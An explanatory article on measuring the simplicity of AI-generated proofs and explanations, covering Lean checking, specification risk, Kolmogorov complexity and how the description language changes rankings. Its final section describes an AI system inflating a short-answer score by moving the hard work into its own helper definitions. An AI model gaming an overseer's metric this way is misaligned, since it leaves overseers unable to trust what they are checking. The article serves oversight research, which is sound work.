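# How to judge the simplicity of AI-generated explanations and proofs

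## What an overseer chooses between, and what "simple" can mean

Judging the simplicity of AI-generated explanations and proofs means ranking several solutions to one problem when an AI system produced them all and more than one appears to work. The solutions may be proofs of the same theorem, formulas that fit the same measurements, or accounts of how another AI model arrives at its outputs. The overseer is the person or institution that has to pick one to trust, use or publish. A simplicity measure is any rule that gives each candidate a number or a rank for how simple it is.

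An overseer often can't read every candidate carefully. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in roughly 17 million lines of code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Even with shorter proofs, an overseer who has a week and six candidates of eighty pages each will read one or two, and needs some basis for choosing which.

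An overseer can want the simpler candidate because it is easier to check, more likely to be right, or easier to learn from. Arguments about simplicity tend to go wrong when they switch from one of these reasons to another.

Ease of checking is the most practical sense of "simple." Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculation. The Indian Express reports that after years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the proof as a whole. Nobody had found a fatal error, but there was too much to check.

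The link between simplicity and correctness is easiest to see with data. A formula with ten adjustable constants can pass through ten measured points whatever process produced them, so its fit is weak evidence that it is right. A formula with two constants is much less likely to fit the same ten points by luck. It is less clear how far this applies to explanations in general.

Simple arguments can also teach, because a reader who understands one can often apply its idea to the next problem. A proof that is correct and easy to check doesn't always do this. If it works through 4,000 cases with the same routine, a machine may check it easily, but the reader may still not learn why the theorem holds.

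### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof states an argument in a language strict enough for a computer program to check every step. Hales later produced one for the Kepler conjecture, which took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. AI systems now do much of the work of translating arguments into formal proofs, and many of them write in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to its own tutorial. Lean proofs usually draw on mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, which is largely the work of human authors and reviewers. Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, reports that it contains 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors.

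Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted with new names from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the tutorial:

```
theorem demo (A B : Prop) (hA : A) (hB : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro hA
  exact And.intro hB hA
```

The first line states that, given proofs hA and hB of the propositions A and B, "A and B and A" is true. The other two lines are tactics, commands that build part of a proof automatically. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two claims into a proof of both. The second line applies it with hA as the left half, which leaves "B and A" to prove, and the third line proves that from hB and hA.

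Lean's checker verifies something else: the proof term, the full step-by-step object that the tactics produce. In this case it is short enough to print:

```
fun A B hA hB => ⟨hA, hB, hA⟩
```

The proof term is a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns the proofs in the right order. The same chapter also gives a version of the proof with five tactics instead of two, and both versions produce exactly the same proof term. A person who counts lines will call one version simpler, though the checker receives the same term from both. A short proof can also produce a long term, as can happen when the single word `simp` starts an automatic search for simplifications.

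Lean's kernel, a small program, verifies the proofs. Subramanian gives its size as about 8,000 lines, and independent programmers have written other checkers to compare its results with. The kernel rejects terms that do not prove the stated theorem, so the tactics and AI systems that produce them do not need to be reliable. But Lean offers no help in choosing between two proofs that have both passed. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* says there is "no technical reason to prefer one proof term over another", so any preference has to come from outside the system.

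Once two proofs have passed the checker, the shorter one is no longer preferable for being easier to check, computing time aside, or for being more likely to be right, since both are valid. The overseer still has to check the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. In its strictest procedure, the overseer writes the intended statement in a trusted file. The comparator tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through one or more checkers and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. This procedure can't detect that the overseer wrote down the wrong statement, so where there is doubt, someone has to review the statement and every definition it refers to.

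Subramanian calls this danger "specification risk" and gives an example from calculus. One mathlib lemma states, without conditions, that the derivative of x^p is p·x^(p−1). This looks false, since the square root (p = 1/2) has no derivative at x = 0. Lean accepts the lemma because mathlib assigns 0 to a derivative that does not exist, and the right-hand side is also 0 at that point by convention. A companion lemma adds the condition that x is not 0 or p is at least 1, which makes it look less simple but also makes it less misleading.

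Simplicity therefore keeps some of its practical value here, but in the statement rather than the proof. An overseer benefits from a statement with few, familiar definitions, however long its proof is. This criterion can't distinguish two proofs of the same formal statement, but it may distinguish two candidates that translate an informal claim into Lean differently.

A checker's verdict also doesn't teach anyone the ideas in a proof. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express in October 2026 that a result contributes through the intuition and techniques it offers as well as through its statement, and asked whether a theorem that nobody can understand counts as proven. It does by the ordinary definition, but her complaint is about what other researchers can learn from it, and for that they need a proof they can follow.

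### Explanations of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, often billions, adjusted automatically during training. Anyone with the file can read these numbers, but reading them doesn't show how the network works. An explanation of a neural network describes how it gets from input to output in terms a person can follow. Some explanations cover only behaviour, such as "it turns down loan applicants whose debts exceed half their income". Others identify parts inside the network and what each contributes.

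Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network does. Suppose the one-line loan rule agrees with the network on 92 applications out of 100, and a rule with six conditions agrees on 99. The longer rule is more faithful but less simple. If the eight applications where the one-line rule and the network disagree all come from one neighbourhood, the overseer should choose the longer rule.

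An explanation can predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Suppose a network adds any two single digits without error. "It carries out addition" and "it has stored a table of 100 sums" both predict all 100 of its answers. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by disabling one part of the network and checking which sums it then gets wrong. If only 3 + 4 fails, the table is the better explanation, even though its 100 entries make it far longer to describe.

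No tool checks explanations of a network the way Lean's kernel checks proofs. An explanation can be more or less faithful to the network, and tests usually cover only a sample of the possible inputs. An overseer comparing such explanations therefore still has all the original reasons to want a simple one, including that it is easier to check.

### Five families of measure

An overseer can measure simplicity by the length of the text, in characters, lines or bits. By line count, the three-line version of the Lean theorem above is simpler than the six-line version. Any such count depends on a description language, the fixed system of symbols, definitions and tools used to write the solution. The ideal form of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, but no program can compute it in general. In practice, overseers use a proxy, a measure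 they can compute in place of one they cannot, or in place of human judgement.

Counting steps means counting the moves in an argument, regardless of how long each one is on the page. One of the two Lean versions has two tactics and the other has five. For a network, one might count the internal parts between input and output that the explanation mentions.

A count of distinct ideas or assumptions includes each one once, however often the argument uses it. The proof with 4,000 cases has thousands of steps but perhaps only one idea. Lean can do a crude version of this count automatically, because its `#print axioms` command lists the axioms on which a theorem depends. Subramanian runs it on a small theorem about encryption and gets one axiom. But a clean Lean proof can depend on at most three axioms, so this count will seldom distinguish two serious candidates, and nobody has an equally mechanical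 way to count ideas.

The computing time a machine needs to check a proof doesn't necessarily depend on the proof's length. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* prove 2 + 2 = 4 with the tactic `decide`, which gives a tiny proof term because the kernel evaluates the claim during the check, whereas `simp` writes out its reasoning in long explicit chains. An overseer can also speed up the check by trusting more software. Compiled code can run some calculations 10,000 times faster than the kernel, according to Subramanian, but then Lean's compiler must also be free of bugs.

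Effort for a human reader might be measured as the number of minutes a competent person needs before they can restate the argument and answer a question about it. A specialist may need five minutes for a page that takes a student an hour, so this measure, unlike the others, requires specifying the reader.

### Two proofs about odd numbers

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, when n = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Mathematicians have long collected different proofs of the same result. *Sums of the first n odd integers* (2023) mentions this practice for the Pythagorean theorem and other results. Two proofs of the sum formula are enough here to compare the measures of simplicity.

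One goes by induction, which means proving the first case and then proving that each case leads to the next:

> For n = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². Suppose the first n odd numbers sum to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². So the claim holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, and therefore it holds for every n.

The other is a picture of nested squares. The digits show which band each cell belongs to:

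```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

> Cut an n-by-n square into L-shaped bands around one corner. Band k has 2k − 1 cells.

| Measure | Induction | Nested squares | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of text | 41 words, with each formula as one word | 15 words and a drawing | Nested squares |
| Steps, spelled out | 4 | 5 | Induction |
| Distinct ideas | 2: induction, and the expansion of (n + 1)² | 1: count the same square in two ways | Nested squares |
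| Computing time to check | A moment, in Lean | No value until someone formalises it | Induction |
| Effort for a reader | Low for anyone at home with algebra | Low for nearly anyone | Probably nested squares |

The induction has four steps: checking the case n = 1, adding the next odd number, rewriting the result as a square and invoking the principle of induction. The picture seems to take only a glance, but a sceptic can ask for five steps: that no cell lies in two bands, that every cell lies in some band, that band k has 2k − 1 cells, that the whole square has n² cells, and that the sizes of the bands therefore add up to n². Someone who accepts the first two just by looking at the picture will count only three steps for it, which reverses the ranking.

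Counting ideas is no more reliable. The drawing shows only n = 4, so the reader has to see that this case is typical. A rule that assigns the cell in row i and column j to band i or band j, whichever is larger, works at every size and can replace that judgment. But a formal proof that the sizes of n separate bands add up to the size of the whole will use induction somewhere. An overseer who counts every underlying assumption could reasonably judge the two proofs equally simple by this measure.

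Which proof is shorter also depends on the language. With mathlib, the induction takes about five lines of Lean. The picture would almost certainly take more, because its author would have to define the bands and prove in code what a reader can see in the drawing. A computer can count the drawing's sixteen cells instantly, but that confirms only that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

The picture seems to teach better than the induction. The induction can't start until the answer, n², is known, and it would work just as well if someone had guessed the formula. Someone who had never heard of the theorem could find it by drawing the bands.

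## Algorithmic complexity and why it cannot be computed

The word counts for the two proofs about odd numbers depend on their phrasing. An editor could probably cut the induction from 41 words to 30 without changing the argument. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem by measuring the shortest description that could replace the given wording. For any file x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops, in a programming language fixed in advance. The file can hold a proof, a formula or a table of measurements, since a computer stores all of them as zeros and ones.

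A string of a million ones has low complexity because a program can print it with a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits in binary. Chaitin's *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (1974) puts the complexity of n ones at about log₂ n bits, plus a constant for the loop.

A string that records a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

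The conditional form, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Let y be the million coin tosses and x the same sequence with every bit flipped. K(x) is still about a million, but K(x|y) is tiny because the program only has to flip every bit of y. The conditional form suits a new Lean proof because the overseer already has mathlib and only wants to know what the proof adds to it.

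Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each came to this idea independently. Solomonoff published it in 1964 and Kolmogorov published his version in 1965. Kolmogorov later wrote that he had reached similar conclusions in 1963–64, before he knew of Solomonoff's work (Vitányi, 2020, *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*). Chaitin proposed the same definition of randomness as Kolmogorov: a string is random if its complexity is about equal to its length. Solomonoff also found a programming language whose programs are at most a constant longer than those of any other language, which limits how much the choice of language can matter for long strings.

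### Why no program can compute K

In the early 1960s, Chaitin took a course at Columbia University in which students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They realised that even if nobody beat a 28-instruction program for weeks, they would still need a proof that 28 was the minimum, and they could not even sketch one.

Running all programs up to about the length of x is not a reliable way to find the shortest one that prints x, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them. A program that has printed nothing after a year might still print x later.

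This rules out one method. The argument that rules out every method comes from Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer that cannot be defined in fewer than a billion characters". That phrase defines the integer in fewer than a hundred characters. In English, one can blame the paradox on the vagueness of "defined". Chaitin replaced English phrases with programs, which leaves nothing vague. His reasoning also shows that no program computes K:

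1. Suppose that someone has a program that computes K(x) for every x.
2. Add a loop that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose that the program and the loop together take 10,000 bits.
3. Set the threshold at 1,000,000. Writing this number takes 20 bits, so the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
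4. The search must succeed. Only finitely many programs have 1,000,000 bits or fewer, and there are infinitely many strings, so some strings have a higher complexity than that.
5. The program therefore prints a string whose complexity exceeds 1,000,000 bits. But a program of 10,020 bits has just printed it, so its complexity is at most 10,020 bits.

This is a contradiction, so the program in step 1 can't exist. The argument doesn't depend on the figure of 10,000. If the program took five million bits, a threshold of ten million would add only 24 bits and produce the same contradiction.

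Vitányi proves the stronger result that no program can compute K correctly for infinitely many strings, even if it gives no output for the rest. We may still be able to work out K for particular strings, especially very short ones.

### An overseer can only know upper bounds

A program can approach K from above, although no program can compute it. Vitányi's procedure runs every program up to roughly the length of x for t steps, records the length of the shortest one that has printed x, and then repeats with a larger t. The recorded length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). But nobody can tell in general when it has, because such a test would make K computable. For any t, the recorded length is also still too high for infinitely many strings.

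For example, NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship* describes a competition to write short Python programs that solve puzzles about coloured grids. In one puzzle, the program receives a 3-by-3 grid and has to build a 9-by-9 grid, with a copy of the original wherever the original has a coloured cell. *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (2025), a contestant's account, reports that his team's best program was 61 bytes long and the best public one was 58.

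His team had used a language model to search for shorter programs during a three-month contest and finished 19th. Without the 58-byte program, they could easily have thought 61 was the minimum, and nobody has shown that 58 is the minimum either. The shorter program is harder to read. The 61-byte program consists of four nested loops, while the 58-byte one calls itself and picks either itself or the function `min` from a list, depending on whether it has received one input or two.

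For small values, a mathematical proof can sometimes settle what a search can't, but Chaitin showed that every formal theory has a limit. Calude, in *Complexity, Provability, and Incompleteness*, states the theorem for any finitely specified, sound and consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic. Each such theory has a fixed number L such that it can't prove "K(x) > L" for any particular x, although infinitely many such statements are true.

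The proof again uses Berry's paradox. Since a computer can check formal proofs, it can generate all possible proofs in order of length and keep the valid ones. Suppose a program does this until it finds a proof that some particular string has a complexity above L, then prints that string. Suppose also that the program takes 10,000 bits, not counting the bits needed to write L. For L = 10,014, writing L takes 14 bits, so the whole program has 10,014 bits. The theory can't contain such a proof, because the program would then print a string whose complexity is supposedly too high for a program of that length.

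The million coin tosses have a complexity above 999,980 bits with a probability of more than 999,999 in a million, yet this theory can't prove that any particular sequence has a complexity of at least 10,015 bits. Adding axioms helps very little, because Chaitin puts the limit for a theory with n bits of axioms at n + c, so each extra bit of axioms raises the limit by about one bit.

Lean has a limit of this kind too. Its kernel is about 8,000 lines long, or about 2.6 million bits at 40 characters a line, and a program that lists all Lean proofs needs little more code than that. If Lean is consistent, it can't prove that any particular file has a complexity much above 2.6 million bits, measured in the kernel's programming language.

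Suppose that the shortest known description of candidate A has 4,000 bits and that of candidate B has 7,000. The overseer knows that K(A) is at most 4,000 and K(B) is at most 7,000. This doesn't settle which is simpler, because someone may later find a description of B with 3,000 bits. Still, if the same program has searched equally thoroughly for short descriptions of both, a gap of 3,000 bits is weak evidence that A is simpler, while a gap of three bytes in 61 is hardly any.

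Vitányi describes a result showing that, for any x of n bits, a computer can produce a list of roughly n² candidate programs that is guaranteed to contain one within a constant of the minimum length. But the overseer can't tell which one it is, because some of the shorter candidates may still be running, and any of them might eventually print x.

### Every theorem has a proof of low complexity

Even an overseer who knew K exactly would get little help from it in choosing between proofs. A program can list all proofs until it reaches one of a given theorem T, then print that proof. The program needs a description of T, plus a checker and a loop whose combined length is a constant c, so its total length is about K(T) + c. Every theorem T therefore has a proof whose complexity is at most about K(T) + c. No proof of T can have a much lower complexity, because a program that prints the proof needs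 only a small change to print T instead.

Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line, and Andrew Wiles's proof takes more than a hundred pages. But by this measure, the theorem has a formal proof that is barely more complex than its statement, apart from the constant. The same is true of every theorem, so the lowest complexity among a theorem's proofs depends on how complex the statement is and barely reflects how hard the theorem is to prove.

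The conditional form, K(P|T), has the same problem. If the program is given the statement, the first proof on the list has a complexity of at most the constant. Another proof P of the same theorem can have a higher complexity, because the program needs extra information to pick it out. K(P|T) therefore measures how many bits are needed to identify a particular proof once the theorem is known. A proof with inventive lemmas and a proof with pointless detours can both score high, while the first proof on the list scores low but may be unreadable.

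The constant does not reflect the running time. If the formal language has 100 symbols, there are 100^1000, or 10^2000, strings of 1,000 characters, too many for any computer to get through. Kolmogorov recognised the problem from the start. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968, a translation of the 1965 paper) concludes that the definition has an important disadvantage because it ignores difficulty. Some objects have very short programs that only work through "computations of a thoroughly unreal duration". Kolmogorov planned to study K_t(x), the length of the shortest program that stays within a permitted difficulty t, which is the same as plain K when t has no limit.

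### Measures that charge for time

Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds the time to the length:

```
Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p) : program p prints x }
```

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it runs. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total, so a billion steps add about 30.

Under Kt, a proof no longer counts as simple just because a short program can find it by blind search. Trying every candidate up to 1,000 characters adds log₂(100^1000), or about 6,640 bits. Writing a 1,000-character proof directly into the program also takes about 6,640 bits, since each character is one of 100 symbols. The blind search saves no bits, and its program also has to contain a checker. A proof can have a Kt well below its written length only if some faster method produces it, for instance by repeating a pattern.

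Unlike K, Kt is computable in principle. One can run every program p for 2^(b−|p|) steps, for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until some program prints x. The value of b at that point is Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number. Berry's argument doesn't apply, because a search for a string with a Kt above 1,000,000 would have to go through something like 2^1,000,000 strings, and the time this takes counts for about a million bits in Kt. But the method is impractical, since if Kt(x) is 300 bits, it takes at least 2^300 steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the overseer has to rely on upper bounds here too, but can easily verify each one by running the program and counting its steps.

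The conversion between steps and bits is also a convention. An overseer who pays for computing time may think a billion steps should count for far more than 30 bits, and one who has to follow the steps by hand certainly will.

Charles Bennett's logical depth keeps time separate from length. It asks how long it takes to produce x from a description that is nearly as short as possible. In one common version, with s as the number of extra bits allowed:

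```
depth_s(x) = min { t(p) : p prints x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }
```

A string of a million ones has little depth, because a short loop prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses also has little depth, despite its high complexity, because the shortest program just copies it out. A proof with a short description, such as "the first proof of T", may be very deep if no equally short program produces it faster. An overseer who receives a short but deep description of a proof still has to do nearly all the work of finding it. Nobody can compute depth in general, because its definition contains K(x).

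### File compressors as proxies

In practice, people usually estimate K with a file compressor such as gzip. The compressed file and the decompression program together make a program that prints the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on K. Compressors are fast, and two overseers who use the same one will get the same number.

Gzip mainly exploits repeated passages and characters that occur more often than others. The first million decimal digits of π have too little of either to help. Gzip can only exploit the fact that there are just ten different digits, which gets them down to about 3.32 bits each, or 415,000 bytes in total. A program of a few hundred characters can print the same digits, so the compressed size overestimates their algorithmic complexity by a factor of about a thousand.

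Vitányi considers compressors reasonable for estimating K, assuming that the data contain no complicated mathematical constructs like π and that their regularities are mostly the kind a good compressor finds. For such data, K is not much smaller than the length of the compressed file. This assumption may be fair for ordinary text or recordings, but it is much less safe for mathematics produced by an AI system, where the overseer may want to detect a short rule with complicated consequences.

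*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) warns that evidence of a preference for simplicity can be circular. If a researcher uses a compressor that detects repetition to confirm that another system prefers simple patterns, the agreement may show only that both detect repetition. The paper also reports an experiment in which hidden rules generated strings of bits. A statistical compressor predicted the next bit substantially better than a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but it was no better at identifying the exact rule or at predicting outside the range of the data. This is a serious weakness for an overseer comparing explanations, because an explanation should supply the rule.

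The same paper favours the coding theorem method, which runs very many tiny programs and treats a string as simple if many of them print it. A theorem links this frequency to K only up to a constant. Vitányi objects that the constant is much larger than 100 bits, while the published experiments concern complexities below about 20. Supporters point out that researchers have tried the method with several kinds of machine and studied whether the rankings stay stable. Stable rankings would make the method more useful for ranking strings, but they wouldn't make the constant smaller, so Vitányi's objection to treating the values as estimates of K still stands.

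### Language models that search for short programs

A language model can look for patterns that gzip misses, either by predicting the data or by writing a program that produces it. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a 592-bit sequence that contains several runs of evenly spaced numbers. Gzip doesn't shorten the sequence at all. A language model that assigns a probability to each next number can encode it in 416 bits, because likely numbers get short codes. A program that describes the runs takes 320 bits. The 416 bits don't include the model, which the recipient needs for decoding and which can take up gigabytes. The program needs only an interpreter.

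In the main test, Yoran and colleagues gave models 128-byte sequences from audio recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA, and shorter synthetic sequences from random programs. They asked for the shortest Python program that prints each sequence, and ran every answer to check it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 44.7% of the synthetic sequences and for between 36.4% and 83.8% of the natural ones, depending on the type of data. Its correct programs were still on average 33% to 94% longer than the gzip-compressed versions of the same sequences. The researchers also read a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and found that more than 95% of those for natural data just wrote out the input in some form.

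The researchers then trained smaller models on a million pairs of sequences and programs written in a special language for composing number sequences. The best model got 92.5% of the synthetic sequences right, and its correct programs were on average 44% shorter than gzip's output. Part of this advantage over gzip came from the language, which gives common operations short codes. The model had learned to find short descriptions of data that came from the same language, but on natural data it was right at most 0.1% of the time.

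These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the systems of autumn 2026 can do. *SuperARC*, a later benchmark by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also tests models on compressing data and predicting how it continues. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that leading language models still fell far short. Hector Zenil, who co-wrote *SuperARC*, also proposed the coding theorem method that Vitányi criticises, so the result needs support from tests that don't depend on that approach.

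Padwal (2025), in *CodeGolf Bench*, compared models with people instead. He gave nine models programming problems from a website where people compete to write the shortest solution, with ten attempts per problem. A correct program scored the percentage of human solutions it beat, and a failed problem scored zero. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 71% across Python and C++. This is much better than the compression tests suggest, but each problem came with a description of what the program should do, so the models didn't have to discover the pattern themselves. Scores also varied with the programming language. Meta's Llama 4 Scout averaged 37% in Python and 17% in C++. If an overseer asked a model like that to shorten two candidates, one in each language, the Python candidate could come out shorter just because the model is better at Python.

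## How the description language changes which solution counts as simplest

An overseer who measures Kolmogorov complexity in Python and one who measures it in C++ will get different numbers for the same explanation. The invariance theorem limits how far apart the numbers can be. It applies to universal languages, meaning those in which a programmer can write an interpreter for any other programming language. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

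```
|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c     for every x
```

Here K_U(x) is the complexity of x measured in U. The constant depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof needs one interpreter in each direction:

1. Write an interpreter for V in U. Suppose it takes a bits.
2. Take the shortest V program that prints x, which has K_V(x) bits, and put the interpreter in front of it. Together they make a U program that prints x, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a.
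3. In the same way, an interpreter for U written in V, with b bits, gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b.
4. Let c be the larger of a and b.

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin. Kolmogorov expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so *War and Peace* would have practically the same complexity in all of them.

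The constant can be small. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, describes a tiny language built for measuring complexity. His page *Binary Lambda Calculus* includes an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. A program in Tromp's language can therefore print anything a Brainfuck program can, with about 829 more bits. He leaves the reverse, an interpreter for his language written in Brainfuck, as an exercise, and it could well be much longer.

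A difference of a few hundred bits between description languages hardly matters for a novel, but an explanation may be only a few hundred bits long. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, distinguishes two readings of the invariance theorem. If we fix two languages and measure longer and longer stretches of one sequence, the complexity per symbol converges to the same value in both. But if we start with a finished sequence and then choose the languages, the difference in complexity can be "literally anything". An overseer judging a finished explanation is in the second situation.

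### Two languages, two rankings

Suppose two explanations fit the same record of tide heights. Explanation A adds up several sine waves, and explanation B calculates each height from the previous two. The language used to describe them can change which one is shorter. A may be shorter in a language with a built-in sine function. B may be shorter in a language that has a short command for rules like B's but no sine function, because A's description must then include instructions for computing sines.

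| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 300 bits | 520 bits |
| Explanation B | 450 bits | 410 bits |

A is simpler in the first language and B in the second. If the interpreter in each direction takes 2,000 bits, the theorem allows each length to change by up to 2,000 bits. The actual changes are only 220 and 40 bits, so both rankings are consistent with the theorem.

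If the gap between A and B is large enough, A is simpler in both languages. Moving from the first language to the second can add at most 2,000 bits to A and take at most 2,000 from B, so B stays longer if it starts more than 4,000 bits longer. Here it starts only 150 bits longer. For an interpreter the size of Lean's kernel, about 2.6 million bits, the gap would have to exceed about 5.2 million. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, conclude that these constants can be so large that they play a major role whenever someone evaluates K.

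Many description languages in practical use aren't universal. For example, you can't write an interpreter for a universal language using formulas with only addition and multiplication, so the invariance theorem gives no constant limit on how much longer descriptions can be in these formulas than in a universal language.

It is also easy to build a universal language in which any chosen object is the simplest. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a string s of a million coin tosses and an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and defines another machine:

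```
U_bad(0)  = s
U_bad(1y) = U_nice(y)
```

On the input 0, U_bad prints s. On any input that starts with 1, it does what U_nice would do with the rest. The complexity of s falls from about a million bits to one, and the complexity of every other string rises by at most one bit. U_bad is still universal, and the invariance theorem still holds for the pair, but the constant is about a million bits because an interpreter for U_bad has to contain s. If s were an eighty-page proof, it would be the simplest proof of its theorem under U_bad.

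### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in the 1950s, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. An object is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well and have the same number of words, but they imply different colors for emeralds first dug up in 2031.

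Judging simplicity by counting the words in a definition favours whichever colour words the speaker started with. "Grue" seems complicated to us because its definition mentions two colours and a date. Goodman responded by adding a second word, "bleen", for objects that are blue if someone examines them before 2030 and green otherwise. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", an object is green if someone examines it before 2030 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Their definition of "green" is exactly as long as our definition of "grue".

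Goodman's solution was to prefer entrenched words, meaning those that people have often used in successful predictions. He relied on the history of a language instead of trying to identify the simpler word by its form alone.

### The search for a natural language

Everyone might have reason to accept a language whose universal machine is very small, because such a machine leaves no room to build in a short code for a favourite string. Tromp's universal machine takes 232 bits. An earlier one of his machines, in a language with just two commands, took 272 bits. Megill's *34-byte Universal Machine* compares this with 5,495 bits for the universal Turing machine in a popular book by Roger Penrose.

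Binary lambda calculus describes everything as functions. The bits 00 start a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of ones followed by a zero stands for a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is written 0010. Long, regular objects have very short descriptions in this language. A 55-bit program prints 65,536 ones, which gzip compresses to 344 bits, and a 167-bit program generates the infinite sequence that marks which numbers are prime.

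This criterion rules out U_bad, since a million random bits can't fit into 232. It helps much less with the tide example. Tromp's program for writing a string twice takes 66 bits on top of the string itself, so for strings shorter than about 66 bits, it is shorter to write the string out twice. Another small language might do the same in 30 bits and need more bits for something else. A few such differences can easily produce a 150-bit gap between two explanations. The criterion is also circular, because Tromp measures the 232 bits in his own language. In a language built for the purpose, U_bad could be a one-bit program.

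Müller tried to avoid this circularity by ranking machines according to how easily other machines turn into them. After reading some random bits, a universal machine may behave exactly like a different machine. U_bad turns into U_nice after reading a single 1, while U_nice would need to read about a million particular bits to turn into U_bad. A long random walk from machine to machine should therefore spend most of its time at natural ones, and the share of time at each could serve as its weight in an average over all languages.

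Müller then proved that no such shares exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof constructs an endless series of machines, each turning into the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that starts on the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the series forever. Some smaller collections of machines do have stable shares. But renaming every machine's outputs by the same computable rule gives another collection with equally stable shares, and the method provides no basis for choosing between the two. "Green" and "grue" differ by a renaming of this kind. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. His theorems cover only his method, but the renaming argument seems to apply to any method based only on how machines behave.

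Delahaye and Zenil proposed using agreement between models of computation as the test of naturalness. They would find a set of models that all produce any given string with similar frequency, and define complexity by that set. But people still have to choose which models to try, and they will mostly try ones they already consider natural.

Sterkenburg doubts that the search for a "most natural" machine can give practical guidance. He thinks an argument for such a machine looks very much like an argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption about which patterns to expect, and he recommends examining that assumption directly. Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem either. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that predictions based on different universal machines converge with enough data, but points out that computable approximations, the only kind an overseer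 can use, lose this guarantee.

The literature gives good reasons to reject a description language that has one candidate solution built in, but no method for choosing between two sensible languages that rank the candidates differently.

### Who writes the definitions

AI systems can do what U_bad does without anyone designing a strange machine. They only have to add definitions. Here is a one-line proof in Lean:

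```
theorem main_result : Claim := Helper.claim
```

If `Helper.claim` is in mathlib, a proof that simply calls it is a good proof, and it is short because other people did the work earlier. If the AI system has just written `Helper.claim` in a separate 3,000-line file, the proof has the same line count. The same problem arises with explanations. "The network turns down non-prime applicants" has six words, but "non-prime" may be the system's own name for a list of forty conditions. Even with the same lemmas, naming conventions and the choice of tactics change a proof's character or tactic count, and researchers have measured these effects in Lean.

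Whoever chooses the definitions therefore controls the score. When the AI system chooses them, an overseer who rewards short answers may get answers whose difficult parts are somewhere the score doesn't count. This can happen even if the system has no intention to deceive. If developers train it on a score that counts only the final theorem, moving material into helper files improves the score, so training will tend to reinforce doing that.

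The overseer can't ban new definitions, because mathematics depends on them. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) compared two lengths for each item in mathlib. The wrapped length counts the symbols in the item as written, and the unwrapped length counts the symbols after expanding every definition into primitive symbols. Wrapped length stays about the same however many layers of definitions lie underneath, while unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest item unwraps to about 10^104 symbols, too many to write out.

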